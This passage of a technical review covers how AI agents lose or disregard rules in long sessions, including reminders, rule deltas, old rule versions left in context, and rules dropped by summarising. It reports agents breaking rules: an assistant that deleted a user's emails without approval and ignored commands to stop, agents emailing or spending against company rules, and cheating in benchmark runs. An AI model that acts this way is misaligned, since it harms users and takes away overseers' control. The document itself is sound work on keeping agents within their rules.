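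The same paper tested reminders that appear only after a breach. The researchers put one rule-breaking reply near the end of an otherwise compliant conversation. Whenever the model broke the rule after that, the next user message restated it. Average compliance at the end rose from 46% to 78% for Gemma 2 27B and by 4 to 7 points for the other three models. Explaining what was wrong with the reply changed these results by at most 2 points.

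A longer correction could reduce compliance. When the message also included a corrected version of the faulty reply, Gemma 7B's compliance with security and alignment rules, most of which banned certain words, averaged 49%, compared with 63% with no correction. Robinette and colleagues think the model had seen the forbidden words too often and began to treat them as allowed. The three larger models showed no such drop on average, but quoting forbidden text in a correction is still an avoidable risk.

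### Reminders during a conversation

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open models play customers in simulated retail and airline conversations, and restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. They measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which received the same goal and history. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. The reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals and profiles rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

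Dongre and colleagues argue that drift levels off instead of growing forever, and that reminders lower the level at which it settles. To estimate that level, they fitted a line to the change in divergence D from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b·D

The paper estimates the stable level as D = −a/b, where the change is zero. With reminders, this estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, although the paper describes the fall as consistent. The paper also takes a negative b as evidence of a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. But random variation around a fixed level would give a b of about −1 without any such force, and three of the six estimates of b are within 0.05 of −1. The reminders did help somewhat in these conversations, but the paper's explanation of why is much less well supported.

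*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of reminders. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, one of four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, all four models rated the latest part of the conversation for 18 symptoms, for a total score from 0 to 54. The symptoms tended to fade as the conversation went on, so a falling score meant drift.

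Some conversations had no reminders. In others, the software inserted either the full persona description, about 160 words, or two sentences telling the model to remember its persona. It inserted the reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24, or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its first value. In a further condition, also triggered by drift, another model compared the current symptom ratings with the first ones and wrote a reminder of two to four sentences on what to correct. The model playing the persona saw each reminder for only one reply.

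| Reminder | When | Fall in score per four turns, after turn 8 | Reduction in drift rate | First and last score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 2.39 | – | 27.5 → 7.6 |
| Two sentences | Fixed schedule | 1.86 | 22% | 26.9 → 10.9 |
| Two sentences | After drift | 1.74 | 27% | 26.6 → 10.6 |
| Full persona | Fixed schedule | 1.56 | 35% | 26.3 → 13.2 |
| Full persona | After drift | 1.47 | 38% | 26.2 → 12.9 |
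| Targeted instruction | After drift | 0.32 | 87% | 26.6 → 18.9 |

Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. When Leins and colleagues pooled the strong and moderate versions of the persona, restating the full persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, but the difference was not significant for either version alone. For the moderate persona, the two-sentence reminder did not differ significantly from no reminder.

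Reminding the model only after it drifted had no overall advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. The fixed schedule always used three reminders, while the drift-triggered conditions typically used four with the full persona and five with the two sentences. Leins and colleagues suggest that a trigger necessarily acts late, because the model has to drift before the software can respond. A higher threshold might have given a different result.

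The 87% reduction doesn't show that targeted wording alone is that much better, because that condition also had an extra model, detailed ratings and a summary of the latest exchange. The instruction writer received the same 18 symptoms that the judges later used to score the result, so it could steer the student directly towards a better score. Leins and colleagues did not test targeted instructions on a fixed schedule.

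A persona is also a general manner that a model can show to varying degrees, whereas a model either obeys or breaks a rule like "never edit files in the billing folder". Software can often detect a breach of such a rule with a simple check instead of a panel of judges, then name the breach in the next reminder.

### How often to remind

No experiment has established how often to remind an agent of a rule. Leins and colleagues' scores suggest that the effect of a transient reminder fades quickly. On the fixed schedule, the student's score changed by less than a point over a four-turn stretch that began with a reminder and fell by about five points over a stretch without one. The stretches without reminders include the steep drop at the start of the conversation, which exaggerates the contrast. The final score came just after a reminder, so the fixed schedules may look better in the table than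 they would have a few turns later.

More frequent reminders made only a small difference. In separate runs with five reminders instead of three, the average fall in score per four turns went from 2.66 to 2.40 points with the two sentences and from 2.19 to 2.12 with the full persona. These averages cover the whole conversation, including the early drop. Five reminders covered only five of the student's 14 replies, so the study didn't test a reminder at every step.

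Gamage's recommended interval, the safe turn depth, is also untested. According to the paper's abstract, repeating the rules before that point restores compliance, but Gamage inferred this from the turns at which compliance fell.

Canaverde and colleagues found that compliance fell faster after each replacement of a rule, which is another reason not to rely on a fixed interval between reminders. If repeating an old rule has the same effect as introducing a new one, the best interval may get shorter as the session goes on. To choose an interval, a designer would have to measure how compliance changes with the number of steps since the last reminder.

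### Why more copies can stop helping

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, studied prompts containing a question followed by up to 1,000 copies of a statement asserting a particular answer. They proved that, under idealised conditions such as an unlimited context window, the model's internal state approaches a limit as the number of copies grows, so further copies eventually change it very little.

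A simplified attention head shows why. Let all the other text have a total weight A and an average content a, and let each copy have a weight B and content b. With N copies, the head passes on

(A·a + N·B·b) / (A + N·B)

Each copy moves the result closer to b, but by less than the one before. In a real model the weights also vary with distance, which the proof accounts for. In such a simplified head, later copies of a policy would add almost nothing to its influence but would still take attention from a fresh instruction.

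Whether the model adopts the asserted answer depends on where the limit lies. Let g be the model's preference for the asserted answer over its original one, so that the answer changes when g becomes positive. For illustration, suppose

g(N) = −3 + m·N / (N + 5)

where m is the most that repetition can ever add. If m is 20, the first copy changes the answer. If m is 4, it takes sixteen copies. If m is 2, g never rises above −1, and no number of copies is enough.

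Hu and colleagues found all three patterns in six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used estimates from the models' internal states to predict whether 1,000 copies would change the preferred answer. The predictions were right in 80% to 86% of cases on average, depending on whether the original and asserted answers were correct. The study tested factual claims rather than rules, and only in small models. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a model will obey a rule if it is repeated often enough. If an agent breaks a rule that appears right before its next action, clearer wording or a check in code is more likely to help than another ten copies.

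### Choosing what to repeat, and how

No published study appears to compare keeping a full copy of a policy at every step of an AI agent's run with using transient copies, timed reminders or a single statement. Robinette and colleagues compared a rule in every message with a rule stated once, but only in artificial chats, and they did not vary how long the copies stayed in context. None of these experiments measured whether repeating an old rule makes a model less likely to obey a new, unrelated one. The guide below therefore mixes tested choices with inferences.

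| Decision | Sensible default | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to repeat | Only if the agent breaks the rule when it is stated once | Inferred from the cost of copies and the differences between models |
| What to repeat | The rule that the agent has just broken or that governs its next action | Partly tested: the targeted instructions of Leins and colleagues worked best, but had extra information behind them |
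| Form | The rule itself in a short, complete sentence, not just "remember your rules" | Partly tested: Leins and colleagues found a modest advantage for full text, with personas |
| After a breach | State the rule again in the next message, without quoting forbidden text | Restating tested by Robinette and colleagues in older chat models; the warning about quoting rests on one small model |
| Position | Near the end of the context, just before the user's latest message | The end tested by Epstein and colleagues; the place before the message inferred |
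| Timing | A fixed schedule, with extra reminders after breaches | Fixed and drift-triggered schedules tested by Leins and colleagues; the combination untested |
| Interval | Whatever keeps compliance acceptable in tests of the agent itself | No tested value for agents |
| Lifetime | One model call, after which the software removes the copy | Transient copies tested by Leins and colleagues, but never against retained ones |
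| Number of copies | The original and one recent copy | Inferred from Leviathan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues |

In the made-up session, the billing rule would stay in the system prompt, and the software would add nothing while the agent followed it. If the agent tried to edit a billing file, the software would repeat only that rule, just before the user's latest message ("change nothing yet, just tell me the cause"), and remove the copy after the call. A rule about approving large orders could stay only in the system prompt until the agent was about to place one, when the software would repeat it.

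## Sending only the rules that changed

To send nothing while an agent follows its rules, and a message only when something is missing, the software has to track which rules are already in the model's context. A session-aware delta is an update that carries only the rules that are new, changed, withdrawn or due for a reminder in a particular session. The phrase is not an established term. "Delta" is a programmer's word for the difference between two versions, and "session-aware" means that the software compares the current policy with what this session's context still contains. Two agents under the same policy can therefore need different updates at the same moment, for example because one has just compacted its history.

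### The procedure

The software keeps a list of deliveries for each session. An entry holds a rule's identifier and version, the step at which the software sent it, the kind of delivery (full text, pointer or withdrawal) and the message that carried it. Before each model call, the software does the following:

```
seen = {}
for d in deliveries, oldest first:
    if d.kind is "full" or "withdrawn", and d.message is still in the context:
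        seen[d.id] = d

update = []
for rule in the rules that apply now:
    d = seen[rule.id]
    if d is missing, or d.kind is "withdrawn":
        update += full text of rule
    else if d.version is not rule.version:
        update += "Replaces version " + d.version + ": " + full text of rule
    else if a reminder is due for rule:
        update += short pointer to rule

for d in seen where d.kind is "full" and rule d.id no longer applies:
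    update += "Rule " + d.id + " no longer applies"

if update is not empty:
    add update to the context
    record each item of update in deliveries
```

At most steps the update is empty, so the software adds nothing. The important line checks whether a message is still in the context. Without this check, the software would have a record of what it had sent but not of what remains in the context, and most failures of such systems come from confusing the two.

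When the user has just sent a message, the update can go directly before it. In the middle of a task, the update has to go at the end, after the latest tool result, because inserting it earlier would change text the provider has already cached.

In the made-up session with the billing rule, the software would send the rule at step 1 and nothing at steps 2 to 4. The context at step 4 would then contain the rule and "change nothing yet, just tell me the cause" once each.

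### A trace of 40 steps

Suppose an 800-token policy contains about a dozen rules. A reminder is due every ten steps from the start of the session, and the count restarts whenever the full policy is resent. Each reminder is a pointer of about 15 tokens, such as "Reminder: the company policy above still applies. Check it before acting." One rule changes at step 15, and compaction removes the policy from the history just before step 25.

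| Step | Reason | What the software sends | Tokens | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The session starts | Full policy | 800 | 800 |
| 10 | A reminder is due | Pointer | 15 | 815 |
| 15 | One rule has changed | The new version of that rule | 60 | 875 |
| 20 | A reminder is due | Pointer | 15 | 890 |
| 25 | Compaction has removed the policy | Full current policy | 800 | 1,690 |
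| 35 | A reminder is due | Pointer | 15 | 1,705 |
| The other 34 | – | Nothing | 0 | 1,705 |

An agent that received a retained copy at every step would get 32,000 tokens, almost 19 times as many as with the delta. Compaction at step 25 would remove its earlier copies too, so its last call would contain 16 copies, or 12,800 tokens, compared with 815 for the delta. If we count each token every time the model processes it, the totals are 348,800 for retained copies and 32,990 for the delta.

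But retained copies are the most wasteful alternative. One permanent copy in the system prompt would come to 32,000 processed tokens, slightly fewer than the delta, so the delta has no benefit if the policy never changes and the agent needs no reminders. It is useful when rules change during a session, because appending a rule preserves the cached text that rewriting the system prompt would invalidate. With cached tokens again at a tenth of the normal price, the delta costs as much as about 4,800 full-price tokens, compared with 32,000 for a transient copy at every step.

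The calculations above cover only cost. No published experiment appears to test whether sending only the changed rules makes an agent better at obeying its rules or the user's latest instruction than other ways of delivering them. The case for better behaviour is indirect, since it rests on fewer copies of the rules meaning less extra text and fewer outdated versions.

### How existing software does it

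When a setting changes, Codex sends only the updated setting. Bolin explains that if the user changes which actions the agent may take without asking, Codex leaves the original permissions message in place and appends a new developer message in the same format. If the working directory changes, Codex appends a new user message. It appends messages instead of editing earlier ones to preserve caching. The new permissions message states the permissions in full, so the model doesn't have to work them out from the old text and a list of edits.

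Compaction can delete rules that the software has already sent. *Agent IDE*, a modified version of Codex, describes a correction to Codex's code that deals with this. Codex stores a reference copy of the session's settings and compares new settings with it. After compaction, it clears the reference copy, so the next regular turn includes all the settings again. The correction also made Codex run compaction before recording an incoming update, because otherwise it could mark the update as delivered just before compaction deleted it.

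Trellis, a toolkit for coding agents, comes closest to the full procedure for rules. A project's developers write their rules in specification files and list in each one which parts of the code it governs. According to Trellis' *Dynamic Spec Loading*, the agent receives a specification's full text, up to 9,400 characters, the first time it touches a matching file in a session. It receives the full text again if the specification changes or if it needs the specification after compaction. Otherwise, it receives nothing more when it touches matching files in the next 45 minutes. The first time it touches one after that, it receives a short "ticket" with the specification's location and a hint to read it. Trellis' *v0.7.0-beta.0* (2026) introduced the feature on 28 July.

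The number of steps that fit in the 45-minute window depends on the agent's speed. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds can take 270 steps, while one that waits two minutes for tests at each step takes about 22. If rules have less effect as more text follows them, a limit in steps or tokens would suit the problem better. Touching the same file again does not extend the window, so an agent that edits one file continuously still gets its reminder.

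Trellis also tries to deliver the rules before the first edit. In Codex, it refuses the first patch that matches a specification the agent hasn't received, returns the rules, and lets the agent try again. In Claude Code, the rules arrive after a file operation, which usually works because Claude Code reads a file before changing it. In OpenCode, another coding agent, Trellis has to put the rules in a tool's error message because OpenCode offers no better channel. A model might give the rules less weight there than in a developer message, but the documentation doesn't report a test of this.

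AgentScope, a kit for building agents, applies the same idea to facts about the session. Before a reasoning step, it can add the current time, the state of the agent's plan and how full the context is, each according to its own timing rule. It keeps these notes in the history so that the model has a record of how much time has passed and when each action happened. Standing instructions belong in the system prompt, and AgentScope doesn't repeat them. However, every injection also includes any fields the developer has defined, so a developer who put a policy in one would accidentally add another copy to the history each time.

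The plugin in Strands Agents discards its text after one call, so it is a poor fit for changed rules. If it delivered the new rule at step 15 of the trace, the context would contain the new version at step 15 but only the old one at step 16. A plugin like this must either supply the complete current text on every call or add only short reminders of text already in the context. It is convenient for reminders because a developer can write a condition that runs before each call and uses information saved from earlier calls to decide whether to add one.

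| Software | What it adds | When | Stays in the history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | The full permissions or environment message | When those settings change | Yes |
| Trellis | Full rules, later a pointer to them | When the agent touches a matching file | Yes, when it works through Claude Code's hooks |
| AgentScope | Time, plan and context use | By a separate timing rule for each | Yes, on purpose |
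| Strands Agents | Whatever the developer's function returns | At a new user message, at every call or on a custom condition | No |

Both Trellis and Strands Agents let the agent continue if rule delivery fails with an error. This is sensible for a naming convention, but it also means a bug can remove a ban on large payments without anyone noticing.

The developers justify these designs by cost, caching and convenience, and their descriptions include no measurements of how well agents follow the rules. The 45-minute and 9,400-character figures are engineering judgements, like the ten-step interval in the trace.

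### Loading rules only when a task needs them

A delta is smaller if fewer rules apply. In *@Skills*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this using skills, which are folders of instructions for particular jobs such as deploying a service. An agent usually keeps a short description of every installed skill in its system prompt and loads the full instructions when a request seems to match. In one real setup, each description took 50 to 280 tokens, and 18 skills added 1,500 to 2,000 tokens to every request. Yin and colleagues also counted 56,804 published skills, including duplicates.

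Yin and colleagues argue that an agent can have fewer than a hundred descriptions that reliably trigger the right skill. They attribute this limit to three things: the descriptions get further from the current request as the session grows, they lengthen every input, and they compete with one another. But they acknowledge that they did not measure the limit, and part of their support is the original IFScale result, which newer models have far surpassed. McMillan's coding sessions are also evidence against a tight limit. Yin and colleagues develop an agent that uses their alternative, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

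Their argument about incentives is stronger. Nobody finds out when the model fails to match a request to a skill, so skill authors pad their descriptions with lists of situations in which the skill should load. In the examples Yin and colleagues examined, padded descriptions took about 20 times as many tokens as plain ones. Padding helps each author a little, but it adds tokens to every step of every agent that has the skill installed.

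In their alternative, the user or the agent names a skill, and the software places its full text at the end of the context, next to the task. The median skill has 921 words, which they estimate at 1,200 to 3,700 tokens. They describe the standing token use as zero, which is true for skills that go unused in a session. But a loaded skill normally stays in the history until compaction or the end of the session. Ten median skills loaded over a long session would add 12,000 to 37,000 tokens.

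Loading by name does not work for prohibitions, because a user who remembered to request the billing rule before each task would hardly need it. Yin and colleagues accept this and would keep security rules and formatting conventions permanently installed, though they recommend fewer than ten such skills.

Software can also load a rule when the agent's action matches a pattern, as Trellis does with file paths. The user doesn't have to remember the rule and the model doesn't have to judge whether it is relevant, but the rule won't load if the pattern fails to cover a relevant action. For example, a pattern for the billing folder would load the rule when the agent opens a file there, but would miss a script in another folder that rewrites invoices. Designers can add patterns for commands as well as files, and should keep a rule permanently in the context if no pattern covers the ways of breaking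 it.

When rules are loaded on demand, it is better to change the procedure slightly so that a rule "applies now" for the rest of the session once the agent has needed it. If the billing rule applies only while the agent is working in the billing folder, the software will send a withdrawal notice whenever the agent opens a file elsewhere, and send the rule again when the agent returns. Withdrawal notices should be kept for rules that someone has withdrawn.

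### Old versions still in view

Appending a changed rule leaves the old version in the context. If the approval limit drops from $10,000 to $5,000 at step 15, both figures remain visible until compaction, and the agent has to use the new one.

In psychology, proactive interference occurs when something learned earlier disrupts memory of something newer. Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for it in *Unable to Forget*. Each model read a randomly ordered stream of updates, such as "visual art: Pollock", to 46 categories, then had to give the latest value for each category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates per category, which ranged from 3 to 400. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category, though under heavy load models also gave words that had never appeared. Larger models resisted interference better, but context window size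 made no significant difference.

A longer stream also means a longer input, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. All 46 categories received the same number of updates, and only the number of categories in the question varied. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories, and its accuracy fell below 5% when it was asked about all 46. Input length therefore can't be the only cause of the errors. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of old values, because the number of old values per category stayed the same and the model had to report more answers.

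Instructing the models to disregard all earlier updates to a category raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered around the instruction. An invented exchange worked much better. Wang and Sun inserted a question about the current values, a made-up answer from the model, and a new request that introduced the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash was then as accurate after 150 updates as it normally was after 30 to 45. A clear break between tasks seems to separate old information from new better than an instruction does. For an agent, the nearest equivalent that doesn't require a made-up exchange is a new session that starts with only the current rules.

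These experiments ended in May 2025, and a policy rarely goes through a hundred versions in one session. With three updates per category, the medium and large models of the time made no mistakes. But the direction of the effect seems general. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models, and in every one, earlier values disrupted the recall of later values more than later values disrupted the recall of earlier ones. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty, so a designer can't count on the agent to ask which version is current.

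The most recent evidence is more reassuring about ordinary policy changes. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o returned an outdated value on 32 of 36 prompts containing 256 old values, even when it reasoned briefly first, while GPT-5 answered all 36 correctly. The study also gave four reasoning models purchasing and scheduling decisions whose constraints had changed along the way. The models chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts, and the other responses were invalid, missing or cut off. This test is the closest to a changed approval limit, and outdated constraints did not lead these models to a wrong choice.

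Strong models often failed when they had to reconstruct the current state from a long chain of changes. Guo and colleagues gave them logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then asked what a slot now contained. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's responses reached the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final contents directly. No policy changes 2,048 times in a session, but this difference is a good reason to send the complete new rule instead of an edit such as "in rule 7, replace the second figure".

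Restating the current value just before the question also helped. In preference dialogues, it raised accuracy in all seven small open models that Guo and colleagues tested, from 5% to 98% in Mistral-7B but only from 42% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. This result supports placing a changed rule late in the context, but it doesn't prove that an agent would obey the rule, because the models were answering direct questions about the value.

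Mentioning an old value can lead a model to give outdated answers, even when the value is labeled as history. Moving such a mention closer to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave none in either position. A notice that "rule 7 no longer applies" is therefore safer than one that repeats the old limit to cancel it.

Guo and colleagues explain the errors with a simplified attention layer that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. If the current version of a rule has score s and each of k old copies has score r, the probability of using the current one is

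e^s / (e^s + k·e^r)

Suppose the current version's score is 2 higher than the old version's. With one old copy in view, as in the trace at step 15, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88%. An agent with retained copies would have 14 old copies in view when the first new one arrived, which would lower the probability to 35%. The probability would return to 88% only once 14 copies of the new version were in view. The gap of 2 is invented, and real models have many layers, but the formula shows why repeating a rule before it changes could make the change harder to apply.

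In SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues found that accuracy recovered after each rule replacement, even with up to nine earlier rules still in the history. This shows that a model can take up a new rule despite a long history containing withdrawn ones, but not that it stops following the old rule. The replacement was usually a different kind of rule, such as one about tone instead of pronouns, rather than a new value for the same limit. The judge also checked only the rule in force, so a model that obeyed both the new rule and the old one would have scored perfectly.

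### When the record and the context disagree

The procedure fails if the software treats text as still in the model's context after it has been removed. After compaction, "the company policy above" may refer to text that is gone, and "replaces version 1" is of little use without version 1. Sending each changed rule in full limits the damage, since the rule still makes sense on its own. The unchanged rules would still be missing, so the software has to resend them.

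Agents can also lose text without compaction. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* starts to hide old tool results when its context is 80% full, prunes more at 85%, and summarises the whole history only at 99%. A rule that arrived in a tool result could disappear at one of the earlier stages. Trellis detects compaction through an event that the coding agent sends and does not read the transcript, so it would miss a deletion that sends no event. If software can inspect the context, it should check whether the rule's message is still there, as the pseudocode does. Otherwise, it should resend the full text on a schedule. Separately, a summary may keep only a shortened version of a rule.

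A new sub-agent has the same gap from its first step. Agents often hand part of a task to a sub-agent with its own conversation history, which doesn't include the policy its parent received. If both share one list of deliveries, the software will treat the policy as already sent and send nothing to the sub-agent. Trellis keeps their histories separate for this or a similar reason. Each sub-agent should start with an empty list so that it receives the full policy. Five sub-agents would receive 4,000 tokens of policy in total, but each context would contain only 800. But a sub-agent that starts with a copy of its parent's history should also get a copy of the list. The software also has to run the comparison for each sub-agent before each call, or a rule that changes while a sub-agent is working will reach only the parent.

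Users can rewind a session too. Suppose the user of the agent in the trace goes back from step 18 to step 12. The message with the changed rule, sent at step 15, is no longer in the history. A simple record that version 2 was sent would leave the agent with version 1 for the rest of the session. The procedure finds that version 1 is now the latest one in view and sends version 2 again. Codex's developers handle the same cases for settings. They save the point of comparison with the session, so that a resumed or branched session can recover it, and update it to match when the user undoes turns. The policy itself must not go back with the session, so rewinding to step 12 does not restore the approval limit that was in force then.

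A model can't apply a rule it doesn't have, so these remedies don't need an experiment with a language model to justify them. Ordinary software tests can check whether the right text reaches the context after a compaction, a rewind or the start of a sub-agent.

### Rules sent but not followed

A correct record proves only that the rule was in the context. The models in SEQUOR and in Gamage's trials broke rules that were still in their context, and a delta that adds nothing at 34 out of 40 steps does little to prevent this. If constant repetition was helping, switching to deltas might even reduce compliance.

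A pointer to text outside the context carries an additional risk, which is that the agent may not read the text. The pointer in the trace refers to a policy that the model can still see, but a Trellis ticket tells the agent to open a file. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent with a memory store that held four notes relevant to its task. Its instruction files mentioned the memory 32 times, but this general advice to look things up evidently did not work, since the agent never consulted the store in 114 turns.

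The agent responded better to entries that the software placed directly in the context. In one run, it looked up all three within seconds. In another, it searched the store once and then worked from the text it had been given. A pointer that arrives at the right moment may therefore prompt the agent to look, but each result comes from a single run. All 12 graded runs in the study passed their tests, so the task was too easy to show whether reading the notes improved the work. For a rule that matters, the full 60-token text is a safer reminder than a 15-token pointer to a file.

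The software can also mark a rule as due when the agent has just broken it, so that the next update includes the rule's full text as a reminder. If the agent then tries the same action again, the software has to block it.

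## Keeping rules in force after summarising, and enforcing some in code

Blocking an action in code matters most when the rule that forbids it is no longer in the model's context. Compaction often causes this, because an agent can continue its task from a summary that contains no rules.

### How a summary drops a rule

Compaction usually starts when the context reaches a set size. The software has a model summarise the work so far, then starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a service that does this automatically once the input passes a threshold set by the developer. AWS's *Compaction* gives the minimum threshold as 50,000 tokens. Anthropic's default prompt instructs the model to include "the state, next steps, learnings etc." Developers can write their own prompt, but it replaces the default entirely, so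 a prompt that covered only the user's restrictions would drop the instruction to record the state of the work.

In the made-up session, a summary might read: "The login fault comes from an expired key. The next step is to patch the login file and run the tests." An agent could continue from that, but its context would no longer include the user's instruction to change nothing yet. The billing rule would also be missing, unless it was in the system prompt.

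The model can't just pick out the rules that will matter. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model has to write the summary before it knows the next request, and that each later compaction starts from the previous summary, so it can't recover lost information and may lose more. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) adds that a summary restates events in new words, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. An agent that doesn't know what compaction removed also has little reason to look for it.

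In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison quoted, Yue explained that this had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent then began deleting emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she found in the agent's files, but told a commenter that one might have remained. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent also ignored repeated commands to stop. Those commands were new, so the lost instruction alone doesn't explain why the agent ignored them.

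Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction* with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction at 100,000 tokens and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived (8%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the message, so they are not fully independent.

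### How many rules survive

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied long programming tasks in which an agent had to rebuild an existing program. The first message contained three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Averaged over all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

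The first summary kept 69% of the rules. If each later summary had kept the same share of the remaining rules, under 3% would have been left after ten compactions, but 36% were. This is probably because the models differ so much. Opus kept most of its rules each time, while Codex lost most of them early. Averages for very late compactions are weaker evidence about the effect of repeated summarising, because Codex compacted far more often than Opus and so supplied more of the late summaries.

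Task scores can hide these losses. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well whether compaction came early or late, since an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, though not a rule that existed only in the conversation. However, Salle and colleagues found that cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not cause it to start.

They also examined 269 instructions from 44 real Claude Code sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The billing rule is the last kind of instruction.

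Wang and colleagues found much lower survival, 17% on average, for rules they inserted into histories of mostly 100,000 tokens. Two of the compactors they tested don't write summaries and kept none of the rules, and some of the histories were made by joining more than a hundred separate chats on similar topics. Rules that occurred naturally in coding sessions survived at most 29% of the time. With only 10,000 tokens of agent history, survival reached about 90%.

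Repeating a rule also made it more likely to survive summarising, though the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. This is an advantage of keeping the copies, but a rule doesn't have to survive the summary if software resends it after compaction.

### What agents do without the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports the main experiment on the consequences. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. The software either kept the full history or compacted it before this last request, and a program checked whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule.

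In the main run, seven models each did nine tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. Each model's percentage in the table comes from 27 episodes.

| Model | Never given the rule | Rule in view | After one compaction | Rule pinned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
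| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Chen concludes from DeepSeek's figures that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the difference of 16 breaches against 10 in 27 episodes could be chance.

For five of the models, a judge model checked whether the rule was still in the compacted context. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. These totals include episodes where Chen added text to interfere with the summary. When three judges rechecked 81 compaction episodes, the rates were almost the same (0% and 40%), although the judges often disagreed and one marked every rule as lost.

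A more direct test used GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so at that length the breaches came from deleting the rule rather than from the model overlooking it. The test didn't cover longer contexts, though, and Anthropic's service compacts at 50,000 tokens or more, over eight times as long. Models can also neglect a rule that is still in their context.

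To find out which model was responsible, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 episodes per cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record in the main run came from its own summaries. When it acted on DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule about half the time. The acting model matters too, although Chen attributes the failures to the summariser, not the agent. In the top row, where the summaries came from DeepSeek, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 episodes and Claude in 5. A designer who uses a cheaper model for summaries should therefore test the two models together, even if the main model does well on its own.

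Compaction increased breaches of company rules much more than breaches of safety norms. In the five tasks that tested company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages, breaches rose from 0% to 50%. In the other four, which tested safety norms such as not disclosing a social security number, breaches rose by only 6 percentage points. Models have learned in training to refuse requests that violate these norms, so they don't depend on having the rule in context. A test suite made up of obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

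The source of the rule also mattered. With three models and the five company rules, breaches rose by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was a tool's output. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message, because the software kept that message and summarised the rest. Operators who control the system message therefore have a good reason to put permanent rules there.

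Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, which probably exaggerates the losses. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and breaches rose from 7% to 28%. But the longer, more careful summaries in Salle and colleagues' study also lost rules, so a generous limit alone does not ensure that rules survive.

### Pinning the rule

With pinning, the software stores a rule outside the history, restores it word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is there. In Chen's study, this used about 47 tokens per compaction and reduced breaches to 0% in all seven models. That result is expected, because the models had never broken the rule while it was in view.

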